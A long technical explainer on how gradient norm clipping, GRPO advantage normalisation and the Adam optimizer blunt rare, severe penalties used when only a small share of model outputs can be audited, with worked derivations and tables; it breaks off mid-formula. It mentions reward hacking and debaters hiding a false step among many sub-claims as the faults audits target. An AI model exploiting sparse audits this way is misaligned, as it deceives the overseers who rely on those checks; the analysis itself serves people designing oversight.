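# How gradient clipping and Adam weaken rare, very large penalties in reinforcement learning

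## How does a rare penalty reach a model's weights?

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, a person or a program scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers of large language models use this method after an initial stage of training on text, to improve skills such as mathematical reasoning and to discourage faults such as false claims. A penalty is a negative score, which makes the output that received it less likely.

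An expert may need hours to check a long proof, so a trainer may be able to check only one output in a thousand. The trainer could try to compensate by imposing a very large penalty whenever a check finds a fault. Whether this works depends partly on the optimizer, the procedure that converts scores into weight changes. Common optimizers limit how far one training step can move the weights, so a penalty a thousand times larger may not have a thousand times the effect.

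### The expected-cost bargain

The case for rare, severe penalties rests on their average size. A penalty of 1,000 with probability 0.001 averages 1, the same as a penalty of 1 applied every time. Becker (1968) argued in *Crime and Punishment* that if offenders are risk neutral (they care only about the average outcome), a lower chance of conviction with a proportionally higher punishment deters them equally well. Becker concluded that, because catching and convicting offenders costs money, the cheapest policy against risk-neutral offenders is to bring the chance of conviction close to zero and raise the punishment to match.

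AI debate is a natural place to try rare, very large penalties. *AI safety via debate* (2018) proposed a scheme in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, and the trainer can instruct the judge to punish misleading statements that the opponent exposes. The opponent cannot always expose them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the problem of obfuscated arguments, in which a debater breaks a claim into many sub-claims, one of them false, and neither debater knows which. The opponent can then only guess. Occasionally auditing a debater's whole argument closely, with a very large penalty for a false step, looks like a remedy that needs few audits.

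In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one Gemini model to play both sides of a debate about mathematics problems, with a weaker model as judge. The reward was the share of eight judge votes, so it lay between 0 and 1. The penalties were mild and covered faults that are easy to detect. Output without the required format received −1 instead of the reward, and critiques over the word limit lost points in proportion to the excess. A close audit of the reasoning would take far more work, so a trainer would have to ration it. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) includes runs of roughly this kind on programming problems, with a penalty of −11.5 and enough audits for only a tenth of the answers that had passed a weaker check.

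Economists have also questioned the use of rare, large penalties. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, accepted multiplying the fine by the chance of conviction as a first approximation, so that a $1,000 fine with a one-in-ten chance of conviction amounts to $100. But he pointed out that extreme punishments for small offenses leave nothing to deter large ones. A thief who would lose a hand for taking five dollars may as well take five thousand. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) treats the auditing of AI models as an inspection game, in which a larger penalty lowers the equilibrium audit probability and leaves the probability of good behavior unchanged. Game theorists call this result the "paradox of penalties". These objections concern how offenders and auditors choose. The optimizer poses a separate problem, which remains even if the trainer fixes the audit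 rate p, the probability that a given output is checked.

### Policy gradients and the advantage

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each position it computes a probability for every possible token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Training algorithms use the logarithm of this product, which is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities. The gradient of the answer's log-probability is a list with one entry for each weight. Moving the weights slightly along the gradient makes the answer more likely, and moving them slightly against it makes the answer less likely.

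Policy-gradient methods multiply this list by the advantage, which measures how much better or worse an episode scored than expected. An episode is one complete attempt at a task, for instance one answer to one question. In the form that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, describe as the most common, the estimate is

ĝ = Ê[ Â · ∇θ log πθ(a | s) ]

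where πθ(a | s) is the probability that a model with weights θ produces output a in situation s, Â is the estimated advantage, ∇θ denotes the gradient with respect to the weights, and Ê is the average over a batch of samples. A good answer has a positive advantage and becomes more likely. A penalized answer has a negative one and becomes less likely.

The size of the penalty enters this formula only through the advantage. *On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients* (Garg, Zhanson et al., 2021) reports measurements consistent with this. Across eight simulated control environments, gradients became increasingly heavy-tailed during training, meaning that extreme values occurred far more often than in a normal distribution. Dividing the gradients by the advantages removed the heavy tails on steps where the model was still the one that had generated the data. The outliers occurred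 mainly among the negative advantages.

Algorithms estimate the expected score in different ways. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), introduced by Schulman and colleagues, typically uses a second network, the critic, to predict it. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular method for training language models to reason, has the model answer the same question several times and uses the group's mean score. Bay and Yearick (2026) explain in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that subtracting such a baseline reduces noise and leaves the expected gradient unchanged.

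Because the baseline is the group's mean score, though, a large penalty on one answer raises the advantage of all the others. Suppose the model answers a question eight times, each answer would earn 1, and an audit of one answer subtracts 1,000. The mean score is then −124, so the audited answer has an advantage of −875 and each of the other seven has an advantage of +125. If one of those seven has the same fault but escaped the audit, the algorithm strongly reinforces the fault in that answer, although such errors average out over many groups.

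GRPO in its original form also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores. In the example, the standard deviation is about 331, so the audited answer's advantage becomes −2.65 and the others become +0.38. A penalty of a million would give the same two numbers because the standard deviation grows in proportion to the penalty, so the penalty's severity is lost before the optimizer acts. Dividing by 331 also shrinks ordinary differences in quality within the group, so a one-point difference between two unaudited answers becomes 0.003.

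Some trainers therefore don't divide advantages by the standard deviation, so large advantages stay large. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) reports on audits without this division, with the product of audit rate and fine held at 1. The most negative advantage was −1.3 in runs with no audits, −7.5 at an audit rate of 0.2 (a fine of 5) and −28.7 at an audit rate of 0.02 (a fine of 50). A few fined samples dominated each update.

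### From the batch average to the weights

A training step averages the gradients from a batch of B episodes, which divides each episode's contribution by B, including that of a rare penalty. With B = 512, a single episode with an advantage of −1,000 enters the average with a factor of −1,000/512, or about −2. The result is one gradient vector for the whole batch, with one entry per model weight.

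The training program then applies global norm clipping, which limits the length (or norm) of the gradient vector. The length is the square root of the sum of the vector's squared entries. If it exceeds a threshold c, the program multiplies every entry by c divided by the length, which reduces the length to c and keeps the direction the same. Shorter vectors are unchanged.

The clipped gradient then goes to the optimizer, very often Adam. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, designed it to keep two running averages for every weight. Adam's equations for a single weight at step t are

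mₜ = β1 · mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β1) · gₜ

vₜ = β2 · vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β2) · gₜ²

m̂ₜ = mₜ / (1 − β1^t)  and  v̂ₜ = vₜ / (1 − β2^t)

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − α · m̂ₜ / (√v̂ₜ + ε)

Here gₜ is the gradient at step t, whether or not it includes a penalty. Kingma and Ba wrote the algorithm to minimize a loss, so its last line has a minus sign. In reinforcement learning, gₜ is the policy gradient with its sign reversed.

The first average, m, sets the direction in which the weights move. β1 is the fraction of the old average kept at each step. At the default of 0.9, m reflects roughly the last ten gradients, so noise that changes direction from step to step largely cancels.

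The second average, v, is a running average of squared gradients, called the second moment. Because the gradients are squared, their signs don't affect it. Its memory is about 1/(1 − β2) steps, or 1,000 steps at the default β2 = 0.999 and 20 steps at β2 = 0.95. Both averages start at zero, so they would be too small early in training. The divisions in the third line correct for this and have little effect once t is well beyond the memory of the averages.

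In the last line, the learning rate α (0.001 by default) sets the scale of the step, and the small constant ε (10⁻⁸ by default) prevents division by zero. Dividing by √v̂ makes the step independent of the gradient's scale. If a trainer multiplied every reward by 100, and so every gradient, both m̂ and √v̂ would grow by a factor of 100 and the weights would move as before, apart from the tiny effect of ε. Ordinarily, no weight moves by much more than α in one step, a limit that Kingma and Ba compare to a trust region around the current weights. A rare penalty differs from a change of scale because it enlarges one gradient but not the ones before and after it.

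### Three kinds of clipping

The word "clipping" refers to three different operations in this process, and they do different things to a penalty.

Reward clipping limits the reward itself, before the algorithm computes any advantages. If a trainer clips rewards to the range from −10 to 10, a penalty of 1,000 becomes a penalty of 10, and no later step can recover the difference.

PPO clips the probability ratio. To get more use out of each batch, PPO takes several gradient steps on the same data, and the ratio r compares the current probability of an output with its probability when the model generated it. For each sample the algorithm maximizes

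min( r · Â, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Â )

with ε = 0.2 as a typical value (unrelated to Adam's ε). For a penalized output, Â is negative. Once r has fallen below 0.8, the expression is constant, its gradient is zero, and the sample stops pushing the weights. That point is the same for a penalty of 10 as for a penalty of 1,000. Before that point the penalty acts at full size: on the first step r equals 1, and Schulman and colleagues note that the clipped and unclipped objectives agree there to first order. In training that takes only one step per batch, ratio clipping thus does nothing to a penalty.

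*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out that clipping limits the incentive in the objective but leaves the probability ratio itself free to move further. One large step can therefore take the ratio well below 0.8. Clipping is still very useful in practice. In tests on seven simulated robotics tasks, Schulman and colleagues recorded an average normalized score of 0.82 with ε = 0.2 and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty on policy change, on a scale where a random policy scored 0.

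Gradient clipping, the global norm clipping described above, comes later and shortens the combined gradient of all 512 episodes in the batch, including those unrelated to the penalty. Garg and colleagues list it separately from the clipping of PPO's objective, and many implementations use both.

### Plain gradient descent keeps the bargain

Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) multiplies the gradient by a learning rate η and moves the weights by the result, without clipping or running averages. A model with a single parameter θ is enough to show the effect of a rare penalty under SGD.

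Let θ measure the model's tendency to commit the fault. On most steps no penalty arrives. The fault pays off when nobody detects it, so the ordinary gradient, of size g, raises θ. Once every N steps a penalty arrives and produces a gradient of size S in the opposite direction. N is the penalty interval, and the severity ratio R = S/g is the number of ordinary gradients that one penalty is worth. Over a cycle of N steps, θ changes by

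η(N − 1)g − ηS = ηg(N − 1 − R)

This is negative exactly when R exceeds N − 1. With one penalty in every 1,000 steps, a severity ratio of 1,000 suppresses the fault and a ratio of 998 does not. The learning rate affects the speed and has no influence on the outcome. (If the step with the penalty also contains the ordinary gradient, the threshold is N instead of N − 1, which hardly matters when N is large.)

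Reddi, Kale and Kumar (2019) study the same arrangement with N = 3 in *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond*. The gradient is C on every third step and −1 on the other two, and the parameter must stay between −1 and 1. The best value is −1 when C > 2, which is the same condition as R > N − 1. With SGD and a gradually shrinking step size, the average excess loss over the best fixed value goes to zero. Adam, at the settings they analyze, ends at +1, the worst allowed value.

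SGD preserves the effect of rare, large penalties because its updates are proportional to the gradient. Doubling a penalty while halving its frequency leaves its total effect unchanged, as it would for Becker's risk-neutral offender. An optimizer that limits large updates is more like Becker's risk-seeking offender, who is deterred more by a higher chance of punishment than by an equal percentage increase in its severity.

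Even for SGD, the result holds only on average. If penalties arrive at random, in a share q = 1/N of steps, the expected change in θ has the same sign as before, but the gaps between penalties vary. With q = 0.05, a stretch of 50 steps has an 8 percent chance of containing no penalty, during which the model drifts toward the fault. The next penalty then corrects the drift in one jump. A gradient describes how the model responds to small changes in its weights, and a jump as large as a thousand ordinary steps may go far beyond the range where that description is accurate. This does no harm in a one-parameter model with constant gradients, but it can make a neural network lose unrelated abilities, which gives trainers good reason to use something other than plain SGD.

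### Rare per episode, less rare per step

The audit rate p applies to episodes, while the penalty interval N counts training steps. A step contains many episodes, so a penalty can be very rare among episodes but fairly common among steps.

Suppose that a share f of episodes contains the fault and that an audit always detects it. An episode then brings a penalty with probability pf. If the episodes are independent, a batch of B episodes contains no penalty with probability (1 − pf)^B, and the share of steps with at least one penalty is

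q = 1 − (1 − pf)^B

Stigler used an expression of the same form for the chance that an offender who commits n offenses suffers at least one conviction.

| Episodes per step (B) | Share with the fault (f) | Audit rate (p) | Share of steps with a penalty (q) | Penalty interval (N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 2.5 |
| 512 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 20 |
| 512 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 196 |
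| 64 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.006 | 157 |

An audit rate of one in a thousand can therefore mean a penalty every 20 steps. As training makes the fault less common, f falls and penalties become rarer. When f drops from 0.1 to 0.01, the interval between penalties grows from 20 steps to almost 200, with no change in the audit rate.

Two features of real training complicate the formula. First, B is the number of episodes in one optimizer step, which can be much smaller than the number the model generates at a time. PPO splits its data into minibatches and passes through them several times, so one penalized episode can appear in several steps. Second, audits are not always independent. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* compares audits of single answers with audits of whole groups of answers to the same problem. Group audits tend to cluster the penalties, so the same number of penalties is spread over fewer steps.

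The severity ratio also depends on the batch. In this example, every undetected fault has an advantage of 1, every penalized fault has an advantage of −1,000, and episodes without the fault contribute nothing. With B = 512 and f = 0.1, the ordinary gradient is about 0.1 and the penalty gradient is 1,000/512, or about 1.95. The severity ratio is therefore 19.5, far below the 1,000-to-1 ratio of the advantages. At an audit rate of 0.001, the threshold N − 1 is 19, so the penalty and the gain nearly cancel under SGD, as they should when the expected penalty equals the gain from the fault. With f = 0.01 the ratio and the threshold are both about 195, and with B = 64 and f = 0.1 both are about 156. Neither batch size nor fault frequency changes the balance under SGD. Norm clipping and Adam respond to the size of the gradient in the step where the penalty arrives, so their effect on a penalty worth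 20 ordinary gradients every 20 steps differs from their effect on one worth 195 every 196 steps.

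## How much of a huge penalty survives gradient norm clipping?

With a threshold of c, global norm clipping turns a batch gradient G of length ‖G‖ into

clip(G) = min(1, c/‖G‖) · G

With a clipping threshold of c = 1, clipping reduces a gradient of length 5 and a gradient of length 5,000 to the same length, 1. Once the penalty gradient S exceeds c, increasing the penalty doesn't move the weights any further. Whether the remaining effect can suppress a fault depends on how often penalties occur and how large the ordinary gradients are compared with c.

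### A remedy for exploding gradients

Researchers introduced clipping to control the enormous gradients that sometimes arise in recurrent neural networks, which read a sequence one element at a time and apply the same weights at every step. *Revisiting Gradient Clipping* (Koloskova, Hendrikx and Stich, 2023) traces the idea to Mikolov's 2012 work on these networks. *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio, 2012) analyzed why the gradients become so large and proposed clipping them by their norm.

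The simplest network in Pascanu and colleagues' analysis has one weight w and no input. It multiplies its state by w at each step, so a starting state x₀ becomes x₀·wᵗ after t steps, and the derivative with respect to w is t·x₀·wᵗ⁻¹. With x₀ = 1 and 50 steps, this derivative is about 0.3 at w = 0.9, 50 at w = 1 and 5,300 at w = 1.1. The second derivative, which measures how sharply the loss surface curves, grows along with the first. They therefore picture the surface as a wide, smooth valley with a steep wall. A normal gradient step at the wall moves the weights far across the valley. A short step in the same direction returns them to the smooth region beside the wall, where training can continue.

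At such a wall, the gradient's direction is useful, but its length reflects how steep the surface is rather than how far the weights need to move. With a rare penalty, the length matters a great deal, because the trainer made the penalty large to make up for all the faults that nobody checked. Clipping removes the length above the threshold in both cases, since the rule depends only on ‖G‖.

Practitioners usually choose the threshold c by rule of thumb. *Learning Over Long Time Lags* (2016) reports that rather small thresholds work well for recurrent networks and that training is not very sensitive to the choice. *SGD with Clipping is Secretly Estimating the Median Gradient* (Schaipp, Garrigos and colleagues, 2024) uses the standard value c = 1 without tuning on three language tasks with small transformers (the type of network behind today's language models). The same value is common in pre-training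 large language models. The number means little by itself because the length of a gradient depends on the model and the loss. In a synthetic test with extreme noise, Schaipp and colleagues set c to 50.

### The break-even share of steps

The one-parameter model from the discussion of plain SGD shows what the threshold does to a rare penalty. Ordinary steps still raise θ, the tendency to commit the fault, by ηg, but a penalty can now lower it by no more than ηc. With penalties in a share q of steps, and as long as g itself is below c, the average change per step is

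η[(1 − q)g − q · min(S, c)]

For S above c, this is negative only if

q > g/(g + c)

The condition no longer depends on the size of the penalty. With g = 0.3 and c = 1, the penalty must occur in more than 23 percent of steps, or at least once every 4.3 steps, to reduce the tendency to commit the fault. If it occurs less often, the tendency grows, however large the penalty is. The condition stays the same if the step with the penalty also contains the ordinary gradient, provided that the norm of their sum is still greater than c, because clipping then reduces that norm to c.

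In the batch described earlier, each step has 512 answers and a tenth of them contain the fault. Suppose the gradient of each answer's log-probability has length 3 and all faulty answers push in the same direction. The ordinary gradient is then 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. A penalized answer with an advantage of −1,000 contributes 3 × 1,000/512, or 5.9. Clipping cuts this to 1, so 17 percent of the penalty survives. At an audit rate of one in a thousand, a penalty occurs about every 20 steps, and the 19 ordinary steps in between contribute 5.7 toward the fault. Under plain SGD, the penalty nearly cancels this gain, but with clipping it removes only 1.

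In this batch, a penalty reaches the clipping threshold at an advantage of about −171, so a penalty of 1,000 or 10,000 changes the weights only as much as a penalty of 171 would. Only more frequent penalties help. The formula for q in terms of the audit rate p gives the minimum rate, shown here for f = 0.1 and two batch sizes.

| Threshold relative to the ordinary gradient (c/g) | Share of steps that need a penalty (q) | Longest workable penalty interval (N) | Minimum audit rate, B = 512 | Minimum audit rate, B = 64 |
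|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 11 | 0.0019 | 0.015 |
| 3.3 | 23% | 4.3 | 0.0051 | 0.041 |
| 2 | 33% | 3 | 0.0079 | 0.063 |
| 1 or less | 50% | 2 | 0.014 | 0.11 |

For the batch of 512 with g = 0.3 and c = 1, the trainer must audit about one answer in 200, five times as many as planned. With minibatches of 64, the minimum is one in 25, because a smaller share of steps includes a penalty when each step has fewer answers. In the last row, the threshold is so low that clipping also shortens the ordinary gradients. Every step then has length c, so a step with a penalty can offset only one ordinary step, and the trainer needs penalties in more than half of all steps.

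Clipping limits the sum of the penalties in a step, so two penalties in the same step don't count twice. Auditing answers in groups tends to put several penalties into one step, which raises the minimum audit rate further.

The minimum share of answers the trainer must audit hardly changes as the fault becomes rarer. If f drops from 0.1 to 0.01, the ordinary gradient drops to 0.03 and the break-even share to 2.9 percent, but penalties also become rarer, so the trainer still needs to audit about 0.6 percent of answers. This is close to 1/171, the share we would expect if clipping caps the penalty at 171 times the gain.

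A threshold that adapts to the training run does not remove the problem. Li, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Training of Neural Networks using Scale Invariant Architectures*, warn that a constant threshold can severely degrade performance. For networks whose output does not depend on the overall scale of their weights, they propose a threshold of

√C · √(2λ/η) · ‖x‖

where ‖x‖ is the length of the weight vector, η the learning rate, λ the weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights) and √C has a default of 2. They derive that gradients of constant length settle at about √(2λ/η)·‖x‖, so the default threshold is twice the normal gradient length. A penalty then counts for at most two ordinary gradients. If the ordinary gradients point entirely toward the fault, the trainer needs a penalty in more than a third of steps.

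Li and colleagues want their rule to act rarely and remove only extremely large gradients, so that the average gradient stays almost unbiased. This is sensible for most kinds of noise, but a rare penalty can account for half or more of the average gradient. Suppose the trainer doubles the penalty to 2,000 in the batch of 512. Without clipping, the average gradient is then about −0.3, which suppresses the fault. Clipping at c = 1 changes only 5 percent of steps but moves the average to +0.24, which reinforces the fault.

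### Penalties that point partly elsewhere

So far the penalty has pointed exactly against the fault. In a model with billions of weights it doesn't. A penalty lowers the probability of every token in the penalized answer, including correct steps, and its gradient reflects the topic and wording as well as the error. If φ is the angle between the penalty gradient and the direction that reduces the fault, only a part S · cos φ reduces the fault. Clipping limits the full length to c, so the useful part is at most c · cos φ, and the break-even condition becomes

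q > g/(g + c · cos φ)

Here g is the part of the ordinary gradient that points toward the fault. With g = 0.3 and c = 1, lowering cos φ from 1 to 0.1 raises the required share of steps from 23 to 75 percent. With 512 answers per step and f = 0.1, reaching 75 percent takes an audit rate of at least 0.027, or one answer in 37. Without clipping, the trainer could compensate for a cosine of 0.1 by making the penalty ten times as large.

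The ordinary gradient averages about 51 faulty answers, so much of what is specific to each answer cancels, and the average points more directly toward the fault. If each answer's gradient has a cosine of 0.1 with the fault direction and the gradients are otherwise unrelated, their average has a cosine of about 0.58. If clipping shortens both the ordinary and the penalty gradients to length c, an ordinary step moves the model toward the fault almost six times as far as a penalty moves it back. Penalties must then occur in more than 85 percent of steps to outweigh the ordinary steps.

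The cosine of 0.1 is an assumption, and the cosines for real penalties may be higher or lower. In *Understanding Gradient Clipping in Private SGD*, Chen, Wu and Hong (2020) compared gradients from single examples with the average gradient while training neural networks, and found that many of the cosines were negative. Their examples were ordinary training data, so the result doesn't give a value for penalties, but it shows that one example can be a poor guide to the right direction for training. A penalty with a negative cosine would push the model toward the fault.

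Clipping also weakens everything else in the batch, because it multiplies every part of the gradient by the same factor. When a penalty of length 5.9 shrinks to 1, the contributions of the other 511 answers shrink by about 83 percent in that step. With a penalty of one million, they shrink by 99.98 percent, though the penalty itself has the same effect as before. Once the gradient exceeds the clipping threshold, a larger penalty only reduces what the model learns from the other answers, including progress in mathematics or writing unrelated to the fault. At the break-even share, clipping would remove most of the ordinary learning from 23 percent of all steps.

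### A median in place of a mean

The case for rare, severe penalties depends on the mean, in which one value of −1,000 can outweigh 999 values of +1. Schaipp and colleagues show that clipping is closely related to estimating a median. The mean minimizes the average squared distance to a set of numbers, which makes it sensitive to distant values. The median minimizes the average distance, and moving an outlier further away doesn't change it. An estimate's breakdown point is the smallest share of a sample that must be corrupted to shift the estimate arbitrarily far. For a sample of n values, it is 1/n for the mean and about half for the median.

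Their argument starts from an estimate m of the median gradient that the training program updates at every step:

mₜ₊₁ = mₜ + clip(gₜ − mₜ)

Each new gradient gₜ can move the estimate m by at most the clipping threshold c, however far gₜ is from m. If the program resets m to zero before each step and uses no momentum (a running average of recent gradients, like the one in Adam), the update becomes clip(gₜ), which is ordinary clipped SGD. With momentum, Schaipp and colleagues find that clipped SGD estimates the mean of the clipped gradients. The break-even condition describes the sign of that mean. In the one-parameter model, if c is so small that clipping shortens every gradient, the mean points in the more common direction, as a median would. As c grows, it approaches the mean of the unclipped gradients.

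The median is useful when outliers are errors. Schaipp and colleagues estimated a fixed vector of ten numbers from samples with symmetric noise, so the median of the samples was the correct answer. As extreme values became more common, plain momentum stopped giving accurate estimates, while the versions with clipping remained accurate. But with a penalty of 1,000 in the batch of 512, a typical run of 20 gradients has 19 values of +0.3 and one of −5.9. The mean is about −0.01 and the median is +0.3, so a method that reduces the effect of outliers also reduces the effect of the penalty.

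Chen and colleagues give a small example of the resulting error. The task is to find the x that minimizes half the average squared distance to three data points, −3, −3 and 9. The answer is their mean, 1. At x = 1 the three gradients are 4, 4 and −8, which add up to zero. Clipping each one at c = 1 turns them into 1, 1 and −1, so their average is 1/3 and training moves x away from the right answer. It settles at −2.5. If the third point were nine million instead of 9, the right answer would be about three million, but clipped training would still settle at −2.5.

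Clipping does no such damage when the noise is symmetric, meaning that any deviation from the true gradient is as likely as an equal deviation in the opposite direction. Chen and colleagues prove that the average clipped gradient then still points broadly along the true gradient, and that training converges, though more slowly if the noise is often large compared with c. In training on two real datasets, they found that the gradients were asymmetric at the start but soon became nearly symmetric. They suggest that this explains why clipping works well in practice even with small thresholds.

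A rare penalty breaks this symmetry. No step contains a reward of similar size in the other direction, so nothing offsets what clipping removes. Chen and colleagues list the distributions for which they expect harm, among them those with several clusters of very unequal size. A training run with rare penalties fits this description, with one cluster of 95 percent of steps near +0.3 and another of 5 percent far below zero. (Skewed noise can also help, in their analysis, if the skew favors the true gradient.)

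Koloskova and colleagues calculated how large the error can be. Let σ be the standard deviation of the gradient noise. They prove that clipped SGD can reduce the length of the true gradient to about

min{σ, σ²/c}

and that for some problems it can get no lower, apart from a constant factor. The second term, σ²/c, shows that a higher threshold reduces the error. But a larger penalty increases σ, so for a fixed threshold the guarantee becomes weaker as the trainer makes the penalty more severe.

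The proof of the lower limit uses a problem that resembles a rare penalty. On most steps the loss is ½x², which pulls x toward 0. On a share q of steps it is ½(x + a)², which pulls x toward −a. The average loss is lowest at x = −qa, which is proportional to both the frequency and the size of the rare pull. With clipping at threshold c, once a is large enough, training settles at −qc/(1 − q), which doesn't depend on a. With q = 0.01 and c = 1, a rare pull of a = 1,000 should move x to −10, but x stops at about −0.01. A pull of a million should move it to −10,000, but x still stops at about −0.01.

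Reducing the step size doesn't remove the error caused by clipping, because that error comes from the average of the clipped gradients, not from how far the weights move at each step. Koloskova and colleagues ran SGD on a quadratic problem with 100 parameters and one-sided noise, and found that smaller step sizes brought training closer to the optimum only when gradients weren't clipped.

Trainers still have good reasons to clip gradients. Plain SGD can fail to converge when the noise is so extreme that its variance may be infinite. *High Probability Convergence of Clipped-SGD Under Heavy-tailed Noise* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2023) proves that clipped SGD converges with high probability under such noise if the trainer chooses suitable step sizes and clipping thresholds. A smaller threshold makes the gradient less variable but more biased, and the proof depends on balancing the two. In that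 setting, most steps need no clipping, and the added stability justifies the bias. The bias does much more harm when training relies on rare penalties, because the clipped steps are the ones that carry the penalty.

### Averaging before clipping

Language-model trainers normally average a batch's gradients and then clip the result once. Training under differential privacy, which limits how much any single example can influence a model, instead clips each example's gradient before averaging. *Clip21* (Khirirat, Horváth and colleagues, 2023) associates severe bias with clipping before averaging. In its example, two parts of a dataset pull a parameter in opposite directions, one more strongly than the other. If both pulls exceed the threshold, clipping makes them equal, they cancel, and training stops far from the optimum. For ordinary training, the paper cites earlier work on privacy for the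 claim that "it usually suffices to clip after averaging", and adds that this order avoids the severe problems it addresses.

If the training program clipped each answer's gradient to length 1 before averaging, the gradient from an undetected fault would shrink from length 3 to 1, and the gradient from a penalty would shrink from 3,000 to 1. One penalty would then offset only one undetected fault, so the trainer would have to audit more than half of all answers. If the program instead averages the gradients of a batch of 512 answers before clipping, one penalty can offset up to 171 undetected faults, and auditing one answer in 200 is enough.

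It doesn't make clipping harmless, though. Khirirat and colleagues rely on a convergence result for full gradients, which are computed from all the data at every step, and they don't consider noise with extreme values. Koloskova and colleagues also find that with full gradients, clipping only slows the early part of training. A full gradient includes penalties in their true proportion, so penalties and gains offset each other before clipping. For the penalty of 2,000, the full gradient is −0.3. Its size is below the threshold c = 1, so clipping leaves it unchanged.

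A batch of 512 answers is too small to remove the bias, since only about one batch in 20 contains a penalty at an audit rate of 0.001. Averaging over the batch smooths out differences among ordinary answers, but when a penalty appears, it still pushes the gradient norm far above the clipping threshold. With a penalty of 2,000, the average is still +0.24.

Larger batches reduce the bias. The penalty gradient's length is the advantage times 3, divided by the batch size, so a penalty of 1,000 produces a gradient of length 5.9 in a batch of 512 and length 1 in a batch of 3,000. Clipping doesn't shrink most penalties in the larger batch. Koloskova and colleagues similarly note that the bias in their example disappears once the threshold is about as large as the rare gradient. Raising the threshold c to 5.9 with a batch of 512 would have the same effect, but clipping would then also let through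 accidental spikes up to about 20 times the length of an ordinary gradient.

A recent proof gives conditions under which the bias disappears for any threshold. Lobanov and Koloskova (2026), in *Avoiding Bias in Clipped SGD for Overparameterized Models under Generalized Smoothness*, note that large models often reach almost zero training loss under clipping, although the earlier theory predicts a lasting error. They assume the strong growth condition,

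E‖∇f(x, ξ)‖² ≤ ρ · ‖∇f(x)‖²

where ∇f(x, ξ) is the gradient from one sample, ∇f(x) is the average gradient and ρ is a constant. The condition implies that where the average gradient is zero, every single gradient is zero too. A model large enough to fit every training example can satisfy it. Lobanov and Koloskova prove that with a batch size of at least 72(ρ − 1), clipped SGD then converges without the usual bias.

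Rare penalties make ρ very large. If penalties dominate the gradient and occur in a fraction r of answers, ρ is about 1/r. With an audit rate of 0.001 and a fault in a tenth of answers, r is 0.0001 and ρ is 10,000, so the proof requires a batch of about 720,000 answers, of which about 72 would be penalized. If the penalty and the gain from the fault nearly cancel, ρ is even larger, because the average gradient is close to zero while individual gradients stay large. When the condition fails, Lobanov and Koloskova find a remaining error of about σ/√B + σ²/(cB), which shrinks as the batch grows.

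A batch of 720,000 answers is sufficient but not necessary, because the proof covers a wide class of problems and every possible threshold. In the one-parameter model with c = 1, a batch of 3,000 is enough. The batch must grow with the penalty, so if the trainer lowers the audit rate to one in 10,000 and raises the penalty to 10,000 to keep the average the same, the batch must contain 30,000 answers. Each of these batches contains about three audited answers, and the minimum audit rate of 0.0051 for a batch of 512 gives a similar 2.6 audits per step. The trainer needs roughly as many audits per step as the length of one answer's gradient divided by c, and more if the penalty's gradient points partly in another direction. A trainer who clips can therefore reduce the total number of audits only by taking fewer, larger steps.

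## What does Adam do with a single huge gradient?

A trainer who relies on rare penalties could turn off norm clipping so that the penalty gradient S reaches Adam at full size. In the same step, Adam adds S to its running average of gradients, m, and S² to its running average of squared gradients, v. When S is very large, m and √v both grow in proportion to it, so its size cancels when Adam divides m by √v to compute the update.

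The simplest case has one weight and a constant ordinary gradient g that pushes it toward the fault. Assume ε is zero and training has run long enough that the bias corrections don't matter. Numbers derived from these assumptions are calculated rather than measured. Before the penalty, m equals g and v equals g², so every ordinary step moves the weight toward the fault by exactly the learning rate.

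### The first update

In the step where the penalty arrives, the gradient is −S, or −R · g, and the averages become

m = β1 · g − (1 − β1) · R · g

v = β2 · g² + (1 − β2) · R² · g²

With R = 1,000 and the default settings of 0.9 and 0.999, m falls from g to −99.1g, while √v rises from g to 31.6g. The weight therefore moves 3.13 learning rates against the fault. A penalty a thousand times larger moves it 3.16 learning rates. As R grows, the first update approaches

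(1 − β1)/√(1 − β2)

Kingma and Ba give this expression as the largest step for a weight whose gradient was zero at every earlier step. Its value depends heavily on β2. *The Hidden Ratio in Adam* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that large-scale training increasingly uses β1 = 0.9 and β2 = 0.95. At those settings the limit is 0.45, so in the step when it arrives, a penalty of any size moves the weight less than half as far as one ordinary gradient does.

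Other gradient patterns can produce larger updates. *SoftSignSGD(S3)* (Peng, Qin and colleagues, 2025) derives a maximum update of about 7.27 times the learning rate at Adam's default settings. Updates reach that size only if gradients keep the same sign and grow by 11 percent at every step, which a rare penalty can't cause. With decay rates of 0.9 and 0.95, the maximum is 1.16 times the learning rate, and with equal decay rates no update exceeds the learning rate. The paper attributes some loss spikes to oversized updates, and *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) describes another way Adam causes them.

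### The push from momentum

Most of the penalty's effect comes after the first update, because m keeps 90 percent of its value from one step to the next. After k further steps, the penalty's share of m is (1 − β1) · β1^k · S, and its share of v is (1 − β2) · β2^k · S². The penalty therefore contributes at most

(1 − β1)/√(1 − β2) · (β1/√β2)^k

learning rates to that update. Adding up all the steps gives a limit on the penalty's total push:

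(1 − β1) / [√(1 − β2) · (1 − β1/√β2)]

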